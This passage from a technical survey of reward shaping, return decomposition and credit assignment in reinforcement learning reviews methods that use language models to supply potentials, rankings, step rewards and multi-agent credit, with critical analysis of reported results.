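where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, this is the original task. At λ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward and the heuristic's score of the next state. In between, the agent's own experience covers the near future and the heuristic stands in for the rest.

A shorter horizon makes the problem easier to learn, but it lets errors in the heuristic affect the result. Cheng and colleagues prove that if h is within ε of V\* in every state, these errors reduce the final return by at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². Adding a constant to h has no effect, because only the differences in h between states matter. The table applies the formula with γ = 0.95 and measures the horizon as 1/(1 − λγ).

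| λ | Horizon in steps | Largest loss from the heuristic's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 (the heuristic has no effect) |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 8.4ε |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 110ε |
| 0 | 1 | 400ε |

These are worst cases, but they show why relying entirely on a rough heuristic is risky. Cheng and colleagues start with a lower λ and raise it during training, so the agent ends up optimising the true task.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous movements. The heuristics came from a handwritten distance formula or from earlier agents' data, with no language model involved. Each result covers 30 runs. In a reaching task with a sparse reward, SAC struggled both on its own and with potential-based shaping, while the heuristic-guided agent learned much faster. Across the experiments, potential-based shaping did worse than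 no shaping. They suggest that it changed the scale of the rewards, to which SAC is very sensitive.

The theorem compares only optimal policies. A neural network with limited training produces an approximation of one, and a reward that is harmless in theory can make that approximation worse.

### Skipping parts of the state space

Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of states that an agent has to explore. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves this for an algorithm that explores by giving a bonus to rarely tried actions. The algorithm is given a rough guess Ṽ of the optimal value function V\* and a factor β such that V\* ≤ βṼ in every state. It uses Ṽ to scale the bonuses and caps its own value estimate for each state at βṼ.

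If even this upper limit makes an action look worse than the best alternative, the algorithm soon stops trying that action. It also stops visiting states it can reach only through that action. The main part of the reward lost during learning then depends on the number of remaining states, which can be far smaller than the total.

In one simulated maze, the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal to the left. A guess led it to soon ignore the right half, which it otherwise explored along with the left. The guess helped much less in a corridor with only one direction to explore. Guesses with β = 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well, but very inaccurate guesses slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

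Gupta and colleagues' guarantee depends on the upper limit being correct. If βṼ is too low along the route to the goal, the algorithm may stop trying that route, whereas potential-based shaping would never make abandoning it permanently optimal. The algorithm uses the guess in bonuses and limits rather than in F, so the result doesn't show that adding F to an ordinary algorithm brings the same gain.

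### Progress functions as potentials

A language model that can judge progress can supply a potential. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a program that divides a robot task into subtasks, identifies the current subtask from the state and calculates overall progress. This progress is the potential, and success earns a separate bonus. The agent also receives an encoded description of its current subtask, such as "Grasp object".

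On two difficult tasks, taking an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright, the method succeeded almost every time, while the alternatives, including Text2Reward, stayed below 15%. Another experiment kept the subtask descriptions and the progress function but used progress itself as the reward at every step. Success rose and then fell, even as the reward kept rising. With this reward, but not with the difference form, an agent can gain by staying in a nearly finished state, like the agent in the open doorway of the key room.

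### Potentials from unreliable rankings

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, used differences between scores to limit the damage from a language model's mistakes. They sampled pairs of consecutive states at random and had a language model choose the better state in each pair. They then trained a scoring model on these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in other work on AI feedback, and rewarded the agent with

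reward = score of the new state − score of the previous state

If the language model gives conflicting answers when it is given the same pair of states several times, the scores of the two states move closer together. If the answers are evenly split, the scores are equal and the agent receives no reward for moving from one state to the other. Uncertainty therefore leads to small rewards. If the reward were the score itself, the agent would still be rewarded for being in either state.

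The tests included three grids, with zero, one and two locked doors respectively. For each language model, the table gives the share of 1,000 pairs that the model ranked correctly, then the share that the scoring model got right after training on those rankings.

| Language model | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69% → 77% | 54% → 55% | 58% → 66% |
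| Mixtral | 76% → 89% | 65% → 74% | 60% → 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93% → 98% | 89% → 97% | 90% → 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100% → 100% | 98% → 98% | 99% → 99% |

The scoring model was usually more accurate than the rankings it learned from, because errors on similar pairs partly cancel out. With the two stronger language models, agents trained on score differences learned faster than agents trained on the scores themselves. When the two weaker models ranked each pair only once, no version of the agent learned to get through the locked doors.

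Ranking each pair more times improved results. In a test with artificial errors on the grid with two locked doors, rankings that were 60% correct led to almost optimal behaviour when each pair had ten of them. This test was favourable because the errors were independent, so correct rankings could usually outnumber wrong ones. Ten independent rankings at 60% accuracy give a correct majority 63% of the time, a tie 20% of the time and a wrong majority 17% of the time. A language model that misunderstands the task would repeat its mistake in all ten. Still, five rankings per pair from Mixtral, whose errors were real, gave better results than one.

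On a simulated hopping robot, the weaker models did better when the agent received the scores directly. The prompt had them compare the robot's speed in two states, and Lin and colleagues think this encouraged the robot to keep accelerating instead of just moving forward.

This reward resembles potential-based shaping, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The formula has no discount factor, and the agent receives no reward from the task. If the formula included the discount factor, every policy would have the same return and the agent would have nothing to learn. The agent learns because the reward departs from the theorem's form, but this also means a wrong score can change the best policy.

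### Potentials from pairs of images

Müller and Kudenko's 2026 method, VLM-PBRS, stays within the theorem. It learns a score r for images in the same way as RL-VLM-F, but with a smaller vision-language model as the judge. The potential is then

Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s)), or 0 if s is terminal

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the potential stays below the goal's reward of 1.

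The researchers compared this with RL-VLM-F's learned reward, which they added directly to the sparse reward. They used four MetaWorld tasks and three tasks in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of distracting objects. To measure the labels' accuracy, they had the vision-language model compare 100 images per task in every combination and order. A model that always chose the same position would score 49.5%.

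| Task | Correct labels | With the potential | With the learned reward added directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | faster than a human-designed reward | interfered with learning |
| Open a window | 54.7% | better than sparse reward | similar to the potential |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | slightly better than sparse reward | worse than sparse reward |
| Open a door | 48.5% | slightly better than sparse reward | worse than sparse reward |
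| Open a microwave | 75.3% | better than sparse reward | similar to the potential |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | better than sparse reward | interfered with learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | better than sparse reward | interfered with learning |

Each result comes from five runs, so the small gains on the drawer and door tasks are weak evidence. The direct reward's failures are more informative, because the potential was learned in the same way from the same kind of labels and did no comparable harm.

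Surprisingly, labels barely above chance still helped. In the MetaWorld tasks, the vision-language model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Because the program shows the images in random order, this bias favours no particular state and mostly cancels out, leaving a small amount of correct information.

In another test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong labels at a chosen rate, and trained 20 agents on the door task at each rate. Learning became clearly faster once 60% of the labels were correct. Below 50%, agents did worse at first than with the sparse reward alone, but they learned the task even when every label was wrong. Müller and Kudenko report that all shaped agents eventually outperformed those trained on the sparse reward alone, perhaps because even misdirected shaping makes an agent explore more. This result may not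 hold in tasks where the goal is harder to reach by chance.

### Giving up the guarantee on purpose

The cancellation that keeps the goal unchanged also removes information about the path the agent took. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) wanted to keep this information when training language models as agents in two text environments, one with household tasks and one with science experiments. For each task, they built a list of milestones from the task description and one successful expert attempt. A fixed model, Qwen3-VL-32B, then judged which milestone the agent had reached, and that milestone determined the potential.

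They calculated the differences with the usual discount γ but added them up with a smaller one, γρ. At ρ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, as in the theorem. With ρ = 0.5 and γ = 1, the potential after the next step has a weight of 0.5, the one after that has 0.25, and so on, so an attempt that makes progress early earns more than one that reaches the same outcome after a long delay.

In separate tests, seven models chose the more advanced of two situations 92.5% of the time on average, and found the right milestone 74.7% of the time. In all six comparisons, agents trained with the potentials succeeded more often than agents trained only on the final outcome, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. Some of this improvement comes from the expert attempt on which each list of milestones is based. Since the theorem no longer applies, an agent could in principle gain reward by reaching a situation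 that the judge wrongly rates as advanced, even if it never finishes the task.

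## Splitting a final score among steps and among agents

Some tasks give only a total reward at the end of an episode, such as the distance a robot has run. *Return decomposition* divides this total among the steps by learning a reward for each one, so that the rewards in an episode add up to the total. The agent then trains on the learned rewards with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Researchers first used language models here to decide which information the learned rewards should depend on.

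### Fitting step rewards to a total

The basic assumption is that the total is approximately a sum of rewards for single steps:

R(τ) ≈ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

where τ is the episode. Every episode then gives one equation. Suppose one episode contains step x three times and step y once and has a total of 5, while another contains each step once and has a total of 3. The only solution is a reward of 1 for x and 2 for y.

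Real totals are noisy, so the equations rarely have an exact solution. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, choose the rewards with the smallest squared error, plus a small penalty on large rewards. If each row of a matrix D counts how often an episode visited each pair of state and action, and the vector R lists the totals, the estimate is

r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹DᵀR

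where λ sets the size of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. They prove a limit on the error of this estimate, measured along the combinations of steps that the episodes cover. One of their motivating examples is a self-driving car, where a person can score a whole drive but would not score every moment of it.

In large tasks, a neural network replaces the table of rewards and learns by minimising the average of (R(τ) − Σ r̂(s_t, a_t))². In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out two difficulties. The network has to process a whole episode, often 1,000 steps, to learn from a single total. And because there are far more steps than totals, many different sets of step rewards fit the totals, and some of them are useless for training an agent.

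Their method, RRD, picks 64 steps at random, adds up their predicted rewards and multiplies the sum by 1,000/64 to estimate the total. This takes less computation, and it also favours predictions that spread the reward evenly across steps. For example, an episode might have four steps and a total reward of 1, with the total estimated from two random steps. If one step has the whole reward, the estimate is equally likely to be 2 or 0, so the average squared error is 1. The error falls to 0 if each step has a reward of 0.25, because the estimate is then always 1. Ren and colleagues tested RRD on simulated robots with 30 runs per task. It generally did better than earlier methods and, in most tasks, better than a version without the preference for even rewards.

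### RUDDER: rewarding changes in a prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, introduced return decomposition in a different form. They train an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence and keeps a memory of it, to predict the episode's total after every step. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction. In the key room, it might look like this:

| Event | Predicted total | Reward |
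|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Pick up the key | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Open the door | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Reach the goal | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The rewards add up to 1. If the last prediction is wrong, the program adds the difference as a reward at the end, so every episode keeps its original total and the best policies stay the same. Potential-based shaping relies on a similar cancellation but keeps the delayed reward, which RUDDER replaces. With perfect predictions, the expected sum of later rewards is always zero, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone.

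Least squares would not do this in the key room. The true reward there is 1 for the step that reaches the goal and 0 for every other step, and these rewards fit every total exactly. With enough varied episodes, least squares would therefore return the sparse reward that the agent started with. It helps when the total hides frequent rewards, as with distance run. RUDDER can also give credit for a step that only makes later success more likely.

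However, a predictor can miss such a step. It can predict the total from the final state, which shows the agent at the goal beside an open door, without any record of the key. To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the network the differences between successive steps, so that later inputs do not repeat what earlier ones contained. They also warn that prediction errors can create false rewards.

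In one artificial task, only the first two of 20 moves affect the outcome. RUDDER learned this task far faster than agents with potential-based shaping, and its advantage grew as the reward was delayed longer. The difference was smaller on 52 Atari games, where adding RUDDER to a standard algorithm led to faster learning on 32 games and a higher final score on 29.

### The light and the door

A fit can also give credit to something that merely happens alongside success. Qu and colleagues describe a task in which the agent has to find a hidden button that opens a door. A light switch is closer and easier to find, but the light doesn't affect the reward. Suppose the agent turns on the light and opens the door in every early success, for a total of 1, and in every failure it does neither, for a total of 0. A fit to these episodes can then give credit to the light.

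The fit then requires only that the two rewards add up to 1. Least squares with a very small penalty on large rewards assigns 0.5 to each, because 0.5² + 0.5² is smaller than the sum of squares for any other split. The agent therefore earns a reward of 0.5 for a useless action. If a language model removes the light from the fit's inputs, the only solution is a reward of 1 for the door.

Data could also have corrected this mistake. One episode in which the agent turns on the light, leaves the door closed and gets a total of 0 shows that the light is worth 0 and the door 1. An agent attracted to the light would soon produce such episodes, so removing the light only saves time.

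Now suppose the light does matter, with a true reward of 0.5 for the light and 0.5 for the door. The table shows the predicted totals when all four kinds of episode are equally common.

| What the agent did | True total | Fit with the light | Fit without the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Door only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

A reward function fitted without the light gets the same input whether the agent turned on the light or did nothing, so it gives the same output, and more episodes cannot fix this. An agent trained on this reward has no reason to touch the switch. A language model that leaves out something that matters therefore causes a permanent error, while leaving in too much makes learning take longer.

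### LaRe step by step

Qu and colleagues' method, LaRe, has a language model choose the information and the agent's own episodes determine what it is worth:

1. From a description of the task and its state, GPT-4o writes and self-verifies a function φ that turns a state and action into a short list of factors.
2. The agent plays an episode with its current policy. The program stores the episode and its total.
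3. The program draws a batch of stored episodes and computes the factors at every step. A neural network f, the *decoder*, turns each list of factors into a reward.
4. Training adjusts the decoder to reduce the loss below.
5. A standard algorithm updates the policy with the reward f(φ(s, a)), and the process returns to step 2.

loss = average of (R(τ) − Σ f(φ(s_t, a_t)))²

If an episode has a total of 6 and the decoder's rewards for its three steps are 1, 2 and 1, the loss is (6 − 4)² = 4, and training raises the rewards. Training can correct the weight of a factor, but it can't add one that the function φ omits, because φ is fixed after the method's first step. The instructions encourage omissions by telling GPT-4o to "use information in observation as little as possible", but they also encourage it to add factors in the merging step.

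### Results on robots, particles and StarCraft

The main tests used four simulated robots and a particle world, where 6, 15 or 30 agents moved as dots on a plane and either covered landmarks or chased prey. Further tests used three maps from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles. Each result covers five runs. The comparison methods included least squares on the raw state, RRD, and uniform redistribution, which gives every step in an episode equal credit.

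| Benchmark | Compared with other decomposition methods | Compared with training on the true step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Robots (4 tasks) | better | similar, sometimes better |
| Particle world (6 tasks) | better | similar, sometimes better |
| StarCraft (3 maps) | better | worse on one map |

In these tasks the researchers hid an existing step reward and gave the agent its sum at the end, so the total was guaranteed to be a sum of step rewards. They also tried one task that breaks this assumption, in which a running half-cheetah robot received 1 if it finished more than 500 units away and 0 otherwise. LaRe still did better than the other methods, but no comparable test covers tasks such as the key room.

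LaRe's learned rewards were also closer to the hidden ones. On the half-cheetah, the absolute difference was 0.7 for LaRe, 9.6 for least squares on the raw state and 10.7 for a version of RRD. The least-squares figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.5. On Reacher, a two-jointed arm, the differences were 0.0002, 0.004 and 0.011, in the same order.

Part of the advantage may come from having fewer inputs, such as an average of 5.6 factors instead of the humanoid's 376 entries. To test this, Qu and colleagues replaced φ with a *variational information bottleneck*, a neural network that learns to compress the state while keeping what helps predict the reward. The bottleneck did much worse than LaRe. This is good evidence that which information is kept matters, as well as how much, since the bottleneck had to learn what to keep from the same scarce totals used to learn the reward.

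The decoder matters too. In one variant, Qu and colleagues removed it and added or subtracted the factors, using the totals only to choose the signs. This did better than training on the undivided total, so the factors contain useful information even without precise weights. Another variant, in which the language model wrote the complete reward, did worse than LaRe on the tasks tested. They modelled this variant on Eureka but describe it as relying only on the language model's response, so it is weak evidence about Eureka's full search.

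LaRe's success at catching prey is harder to explain by the quality of individual factors, because their average correlation with the true reward was only 0.12 in that task. The correlation may be low because catches are rare, so even a relevant factor such as distance to the prey correlates weakly with the reward. A decoder can learn that distance matters only at close range, which a linear correlation does not capture.

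### What the theory covers

Qu and colleagues also offer a proof that LaRe learns better than methods that use the raw state. It builds on Efroni and colleagues' result for a task with S states and A actions, in which the limit on the error of the estimated rewards grows with √(SA) and the limit on *regret*, the total reward the agent loses while learning, grows with SA. Qu and colleagues replace SA with |D|, the number of distinct lists of factors that φ can produce. If φ reduces 1,000 state-action pairs to 10 distinct lists, the limit on the error becomes 10 times smaller and the limit on regret 100 times smaller.

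The proof assumes that some function of the factors equals the true reward exactly, so φ must keep everything the reward depends on. In the light-and-door example, this holds only if the light doesn't affect the reward. Without this assumption, the best φ under the formula would be one that discards all information about the state, because returning the same list for every state gives the smallest |D|.

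Even a perfect φ would not make the formula informative for the robots. The number |D| counts distinct values, whereas the reduction from 376 to 5.6 is in the length of the list. A single continuous factor, such as height, already has infinitely many possible values, so SA and |D| are both infinite and the proof no longer shows that one limit is tighter than the other.

The regret result is also for a different learning algorithm from those used in the experiments, which were TD3, a standard algorithm for robots, and other standard methods for teams. The algorithm in the regret result chooses policies by adding a bonus for uncertainty to their estimated value. Efroni and colleagues analyse it assuming the task's dynamics are known, and they note that its central calculation is too hard to carry out in practice. The mathematics therefore supports the general idea that fewer relevant inputs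 make rewards easier to estimate, but the evidence that LaRe works comes from the experiments.

### Can a learned reward beat the true one?

On some tasks, agents trained with LaRe scored higher than those trained on the true step rewards. Qu and colleagues think the factors capture implicit aspects of the task, such as stability and efficiency, that the true reward leaves out.

A likely explanation is that LaRe's learned reward was easier to train on. It may have been smoother or had a more convenient scale, which can matter when training stops before the agent reaches the best policy. LaRe cannot have found a better objective by the measure in these experiments, because the score is the sum of the true step rewards and no policy can score higher than one that maximises that sum. The decoder also learns to reproduce this sum, and a stability factor gains weight only if it helps predict it.

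The prompt also included more of the true reward than the comparison suggests. In HumanoidStandup, the true reward increases with height and penalises torque, and the task description included instructions to make the robot stand and to "prevent excessive torque norm". Qu and colleagues cite factors for height and safe control as signs that the language model understood the task, but both were already in the prompt. GPT-4o added the remaining factors, including the orientation factor, which never scores standing higher than lying flat.

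The other methods received none of this description. The results show that knowledge of the task helps, but not how much of that knowledge came from the language model. A useful extra baseline would be to have a person read the same description and select height and torque by hand. LaRe also did better than the other methods on *Triangle Area*, a task that Qu and colleagues invented so that GPT-4o could not have seen it.

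Two later methods change what the language model supplies. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) makes the factors depend on the agent's current subgoal and uses an LSTM in the style of RUDDER to distribute the reward. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) has a language model identify which events in an episode explain its outcome and passes the existing reward back to those events. It accepts only events that occurred and does not define a new reward function.

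### One total for several agents

If several agents share a total reward, the fit has to divide it among agents as well as steps. This creates an ambiguity like the one with the light and the door. When one agent fetches the key and another walks to the goal in every successful episode, any division of the reward between them fits the totals.

A shared reward can also teach an agent to do nothing. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid in which two agents must trigger two switches to open a door. Both agents earn 1 whenever either of them triggers a switch. If one agent learns to trigger both, the other can earn 2 without moving, although the team would finish sooner if each agent took one switch.

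In the particle world, LaRe gives every agent its own reward at each step. When Qu and colleagues instead gave every agent the team's average reward, performance fell considerably. The StarCraft experiments could not use individual rewards because their learning algorithm needs one reward for the whole team. Qu and colleagues suspect this is why every decomposition method fell short of the true reward on the map with the most varied units.

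### Rankings from each agent's viewpoint

Lin and colleagues' method, LCA, extends their earlier work on noisy rankings to teams. A language model has difficulty ranking two situations if one agent has made a good move in between and another a bad one. LCA avoids this by asking about one agent at a time:

1. A program describes the situation before and after a move, labelling one agent "ego" and the others "teammate".
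2. The language model judges whether the ego agent's action helped the team.
3. A scoring model learns from these judgements with the Bradley-Terry formula. Agents with the same role share a model.
4. Each agent receives the score of its new situation minus the score of the previous one, or 0 if it stood still.

If one agent steps towards a switch while the other walks away from it, the first now gets a positive reward and the second a negative one.

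The wording of the question to the language model matters because two agents can each wait for the other to choose a switch when the best action depends on what the other will do. Lin and colleagues therefore tell the model to assume that the teammate will do what is best for the team.

They tested LCA with three random seeds on the switches task and two others. In Victim-Rubble, one agent heals victims and another clears the rubble in their way. In Pistonball, five pistons push a ball to the left. The table shows how agents did when the language model ranked each pair of situations once.

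| Task | Pairs ranked | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B, compressed | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two switches | 4,400 | best possible return | learned more slowly | failed |
| Victim-Rubble | 4,000 | best possible return | best possible return | best possible return |
| Pistonball | 1,000 | learned, but more slowly | best policy | best policy |

With two rankings per pair, the 70B model reached the best possible return on the switches task. In a test with artificial errors on the same task, agents failed when each pair was ranked once, with 70% accuracy. Four rankings per pair at that accuracy produced some useful policies, and four at 80% accuracy led to the best return. The errors were random, as in the earlier test, and random errors favour repeated ranking.

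The comparison methods received team rewards, in some cases with simple individual rewards added. They mostly learned more slowly or failed within the same number of steps. Training lasted only 18,000 steps on Pistonball and up to 250,000 on the grids, and Lin and colleagues note that two of the methods improved much faster after a few hundred thousand steps. The results therefore compare how quickly the methods learn, not how well they can eventually perform.

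The researchers supplied some of the knowledge themselves. For Victim-Rubble, they listed in the prompt which pieces of rubble block which rooms and wrote that the healing agent should start with the victims it can already reach. The list of key steps for each task came from an episode in which the team succeeded, and such an episode may be hard to obtain when success is rare.

Like the score differences in Lin and colleagues' earlier work, these rewards fall outside the shaping theorem. The exception for standing still also means that the differences in score no longer cancel. If an agent's score falls while it waits, because of something a teammate did, the agent loses no reward and can be rewarded again for the same improvement.

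### A written formula in place of a mixing network

Another way to assign credit among agents is to divide a value instead of a reward. Each agent i estimates Q_i, the expected team return for its own action given what it has observed. A *mixing network* combines these estimates into one value for the team, Q_tot, and training compares Q_tot with the rewards the team receives. QMIX, the best-known such method, trains the mixing network together with the agents.

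Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QLLM*, replace the network with a formula that a language model writes before training:

Q_tot = w₁(s)Q₁ + w₂(s)Q₂ + … + w_n(s)Q_n + b(s)

The weights w and the constant b depend on the state s of the whole task. The weights determine how much each agent learns from an error in Q_tot. If two agents have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the learning signal for the first agent's estimate is about 2.3 times as strong as the signal for the second's.

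One language model, DeepSeek-R1 in most experiments, writes three candidate formulas as code and corrects any that crash. A second instance of the model compares the candidates and chooses one, which becomes the reference for the next round. After three rounds, the chosen formula stays fixed. Unlike Eureka, this search trains no agents, so each round takes about 15 minutes, but the second instance chooses entirely by how plausible the code looks.

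Li and colleagues tested QLLM on a foraging game, simulated football, the particle world and StarCraft, with five runs for most results. It did better than QMIX and the other comparison methods, and needed 14% to 37% fewer trainable parameters than they did on average. Training for two million steps on StarCraft took 5.4 hours, compared with 9.1 for QMIX. A version with a single draft and no evaluation was only slightly better than QMIX on StarCraft, but one draft was enough on an easier task in the particle world.

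The StarCraft prompt contains much of the strategy. In one battle, three ranged units face five that can attack only at close range. The prompt includes advice that the ranged units should keep their distance while shooting, the range of distances, and an instruction to assign more weight to agents that do this. It also contains rules for dead units and for weapons not ready to fire. QLLM's success there shows that such advice can be used well in a written formula, but it is weak evidence that the language model knew the tactics.

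Li and colleagues print one complete formula, for a football exercise with three attackers and a goalkeeper against two opponents. They present it as an example of readable tactical reasoning. The formula is meant to give extra weight to the player with the ball near the opponents' goal and to well-placed teammates, but the code does not do this if the prompt describes the state correctly.

| What the code reads | Meaning in the code | Meaning in the prompt |
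|---|---|---|
| First of the three possession entries is 1 | our team has the ball | nobody has the ball |
| Entries 97–100 | which of our players has the ball | invalid information |

When the team has the ball, the code therefore applies the defending rule, which favours players near the ball. It applies the attacking rules only when nobody has the ball. If one player has the ball and the other three are each one unit away, the formula gives a weight of about 0.35 to the player with the ball and 0.22 to each of the others, which is close to an equal division.

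QLLM still did better than the other methods in football. If the experiments used the printed code, the described tactics cannot explain this result. Equal or nearly equal weights may be easier to learn with than a mixing network that changes during training. Like the faulty orientation factor for the humanoid, the error passed every automatic check because the code ran. Unlike LaRe, QLLM has no decoder that could reduce the influence of a faulty rule, although the agents can adapt their own estimates to it.

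The weights in the formula also must not be negative. If an agent's weight were negative, Q_tot would rise when that agent chose an action with a lower estimate, so agents that each picked their own best action would no longer make the best choice for the team. Li and colleagues allow any weights in principle, but the football code avoids the problem with a *softmax*, a function that makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to 1.

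### Credit written in words

*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit in words rather than numbers. Each agent is a language model whose policy is a set of written instructions. After several episodes, another language model, the *critic*, reads everything that happened and writes an assessment of each agent. Further calls to a language model turn the assessments into suggested changes, combine the suggestions from different episodes and rewrite the instructions.

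In one example from Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook soup, an order fails because one agent puts out plates when its partner still needs an onion. The team's reward shows only that the order failed. The critic traces the delay to the first agent and tells it to pay attention to what its partner needs. A numerical score could assign the same blame but couldn't include this advice on what to do differently.

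Yao and colleagues compared LangMARL with seven other methods for prompting language models or improving their prompts. The agents used GPT-4o-mini in the games and GPT-3.5-turbo for question answering, mathematics and programming. The table shows some of the results after five rounds of training.

| Task | Best other method | LangMARL |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, questions that combine several facts (accuracy) | 59.1% | 60.2% |
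| MATH, mathematics problems (accuracy) | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| HumanEval, programming (share solved) | 70.1% | 73.2% |
| Overcooked, agents must pass items to each other (reward) | 138.5 | 148.9 |
| Overcooked, agents circulate in a ring (reward) | 163.8 | 184.4 |
| Pistonball, 10 pistons (reward) | 33.5 | 37.2 |
| Pistonball, 20 pistons (reward) | 14.3 | 22.9 |

LangMARL had the highest average on every task, but its leads on the first three are small, and the averages are reported without a measure of spread. The more informative test trained all agents on the team's result instead of individual assessments. Learning became less stable, and performance fell clearly in both Overcooked and Pistonball. This supports assigning credit to individual agents, at least in these games.

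Return decomposition requires step rewards to add up to the observed total, so wrong rewards eventually produce errors in the fit. The critic's written assessments have no such constraint. If the critic blames the wrong agent, the mistake shows up only later, when the rewritten instructions fail to improve the team's reward. Yao and colleagues expect difficulties in tasks that run for hundreds of steps, where early mistakes have consequences much later.

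When a team can repeat an episode, experimenters can measure an agent's contribution instead of asking a language model to judge it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's result with the result when one agent is missing, and credits that agent with the difference. In tests on mathematics problems with two language models, this often improved their reasoning, but the gains varied between models and datasets. The method does not split the team's reward among the agents. If one agent must fetch the key and another must reach the goal, removing either reduces the reward from 1 to 0, so each gets a credit of 1 and the credits add up to 2.

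*COSAC* (2026) estimates each agent's contribution by grouping its outputs by the answer they contain. In a test where four small language models took turns answering science questions, it had the best results over training, whether the reward was for individual correctness, agreement on the correct answer, or a mixture. Its advantage was clearest when the reward depended on agreement. When only individual correctness counted, a method without this kind of credit ended training with a slightly higher average reward, but the difference was within the margin of error.

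## Judging single steps in hindsight

A language model can also judge an agent's steps one at a time, without fitting anything to the episode's total reward. The simplest methods give the model only the situation before and after a step. Others also include what happened later, which should make it easier to tell whether the step helped. Much recent work uses these judgements to train language-model agents.

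### Did this step achieve a subgoal?

Pignatelli and colleagues collected their 256 key-room moves to test CALM. In this method, a language model breaks the task into subgoals, and the agent would earn an extra reward of 1 for each move that the model judges to have achieved a subgoal. Unlike potential-based shaping, this extra reward can change which policy is best.

The researchers tested the judgements but did not train an agent on them. The table compares a person's labels with the answers the models gave when they saw the whole screen and chose their own subgoals. The last row, calculated for comparison, is for a program that always reports an achievement.

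| Judge | F1 score | Achievements found (of 171) | False reports (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.82 | 165 | 66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80 | 153 | 59 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.77 | 145 | 60 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.74 | 130 | 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 90 | 53 |
| Command R | 0.56 | 80 | 33 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 0.80 | 171 | 85 |

Pignatelli and colleagues say the two Llama models perform close to human level. But two-thirds of the moves in this test were real achievements, so a program that always answers "yes" scores almost as well as the best model.

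Some of the false reports may have occurred because the models and the person counted different subgoals, rather than because the models misread the screen. The person counted only picking up the key and unlocking the door, while the models often added subgoals such as going to an object. A step that reached the key would count as an achievement for the model but not for the person. Pignatelli and colleagues think such a mismatch is the most likely reason some models did worse on cropped screens. When given the whole screen and a prompt that named the two subgoals, Llama 3 70B made only 3 false reports, but it found only 85 of the 171 achievements.

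### When achievements are rare

In real play, far fewer than two-thirds of moves achieve a subgoal. An agent that picks up the key once and unlocks the door once in 200 moves achieves a subgoal with 1% of its moves. The table applies Llama 3 70B's error rates to 10,000 moves, 100 of which achieve a subgoal.

| | Own subgoals | Subgoals given |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for the 100 real achievements | 96 | 50 |
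| Rewards for the other 9,900 moves | 7,687 | 349 |
| Share of rewards that are deserved | 1.2% | 12% |

If the model chose its own subgoals, it would reward more than three-quarters of all moves, but only about 1% of those rewards would be correct by the person's standard. An agent could earn about 0.78 per move by wandering around, so it would have little reason to finish the episode for a single reward of 1. The model gives much better rewards when the prompt names the subgoals, even though its F1 score falls from 0.82 to 0.66.

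For half of the rewards to be deserved, the judge can make false reports on at most about 1% of ordinary moves. Newer models may manage this, but a test with 85 such moves is too small to confirm it, because a judge that makes no false reports in the test could still make them on 3.5% of moves in the long run. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 moves without a false report.

### Advice that changes the agent's choices

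CALM's judge doesn't see how the episode continued. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) introduces RICL, in which the judge reads the rest of the episode first. The agent is a language model that reads a description of its situation and gives each possible action a probability. RICL has four steps:

1. The agent plays an episode.
2. For each move, another language model, the *reflector*, reads the situation, the action and everything that followed, including any reward. It then writes advice for that situation, such as "Prioritize picking up the green key first".
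3. The program adds the advice to the agent's prompt for the same situation and computes the action probabilities again.
4. It converts the change in the probabilities into advantages.

The conversion is

advantage = β × log(probability with advice / probability without advice) + constant

A common learning rule multiplies each action's probability by e^(advantage/β), where β controls the size of the change, and rescales the results to add up to 1. RICL works backwards from the change in probabilities to the advantages that would have produced it. Its formula includes a constant that is the same for every action in a given situation.

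Suppose the agent is facing the key and the reflector's advice is to pick it up. In the table, β = 1 and the constant is set so that the average advantage under the original probabilities is zero.

| Action | Without advice | With advice | Log of the ratio | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.10 | +1.46 |
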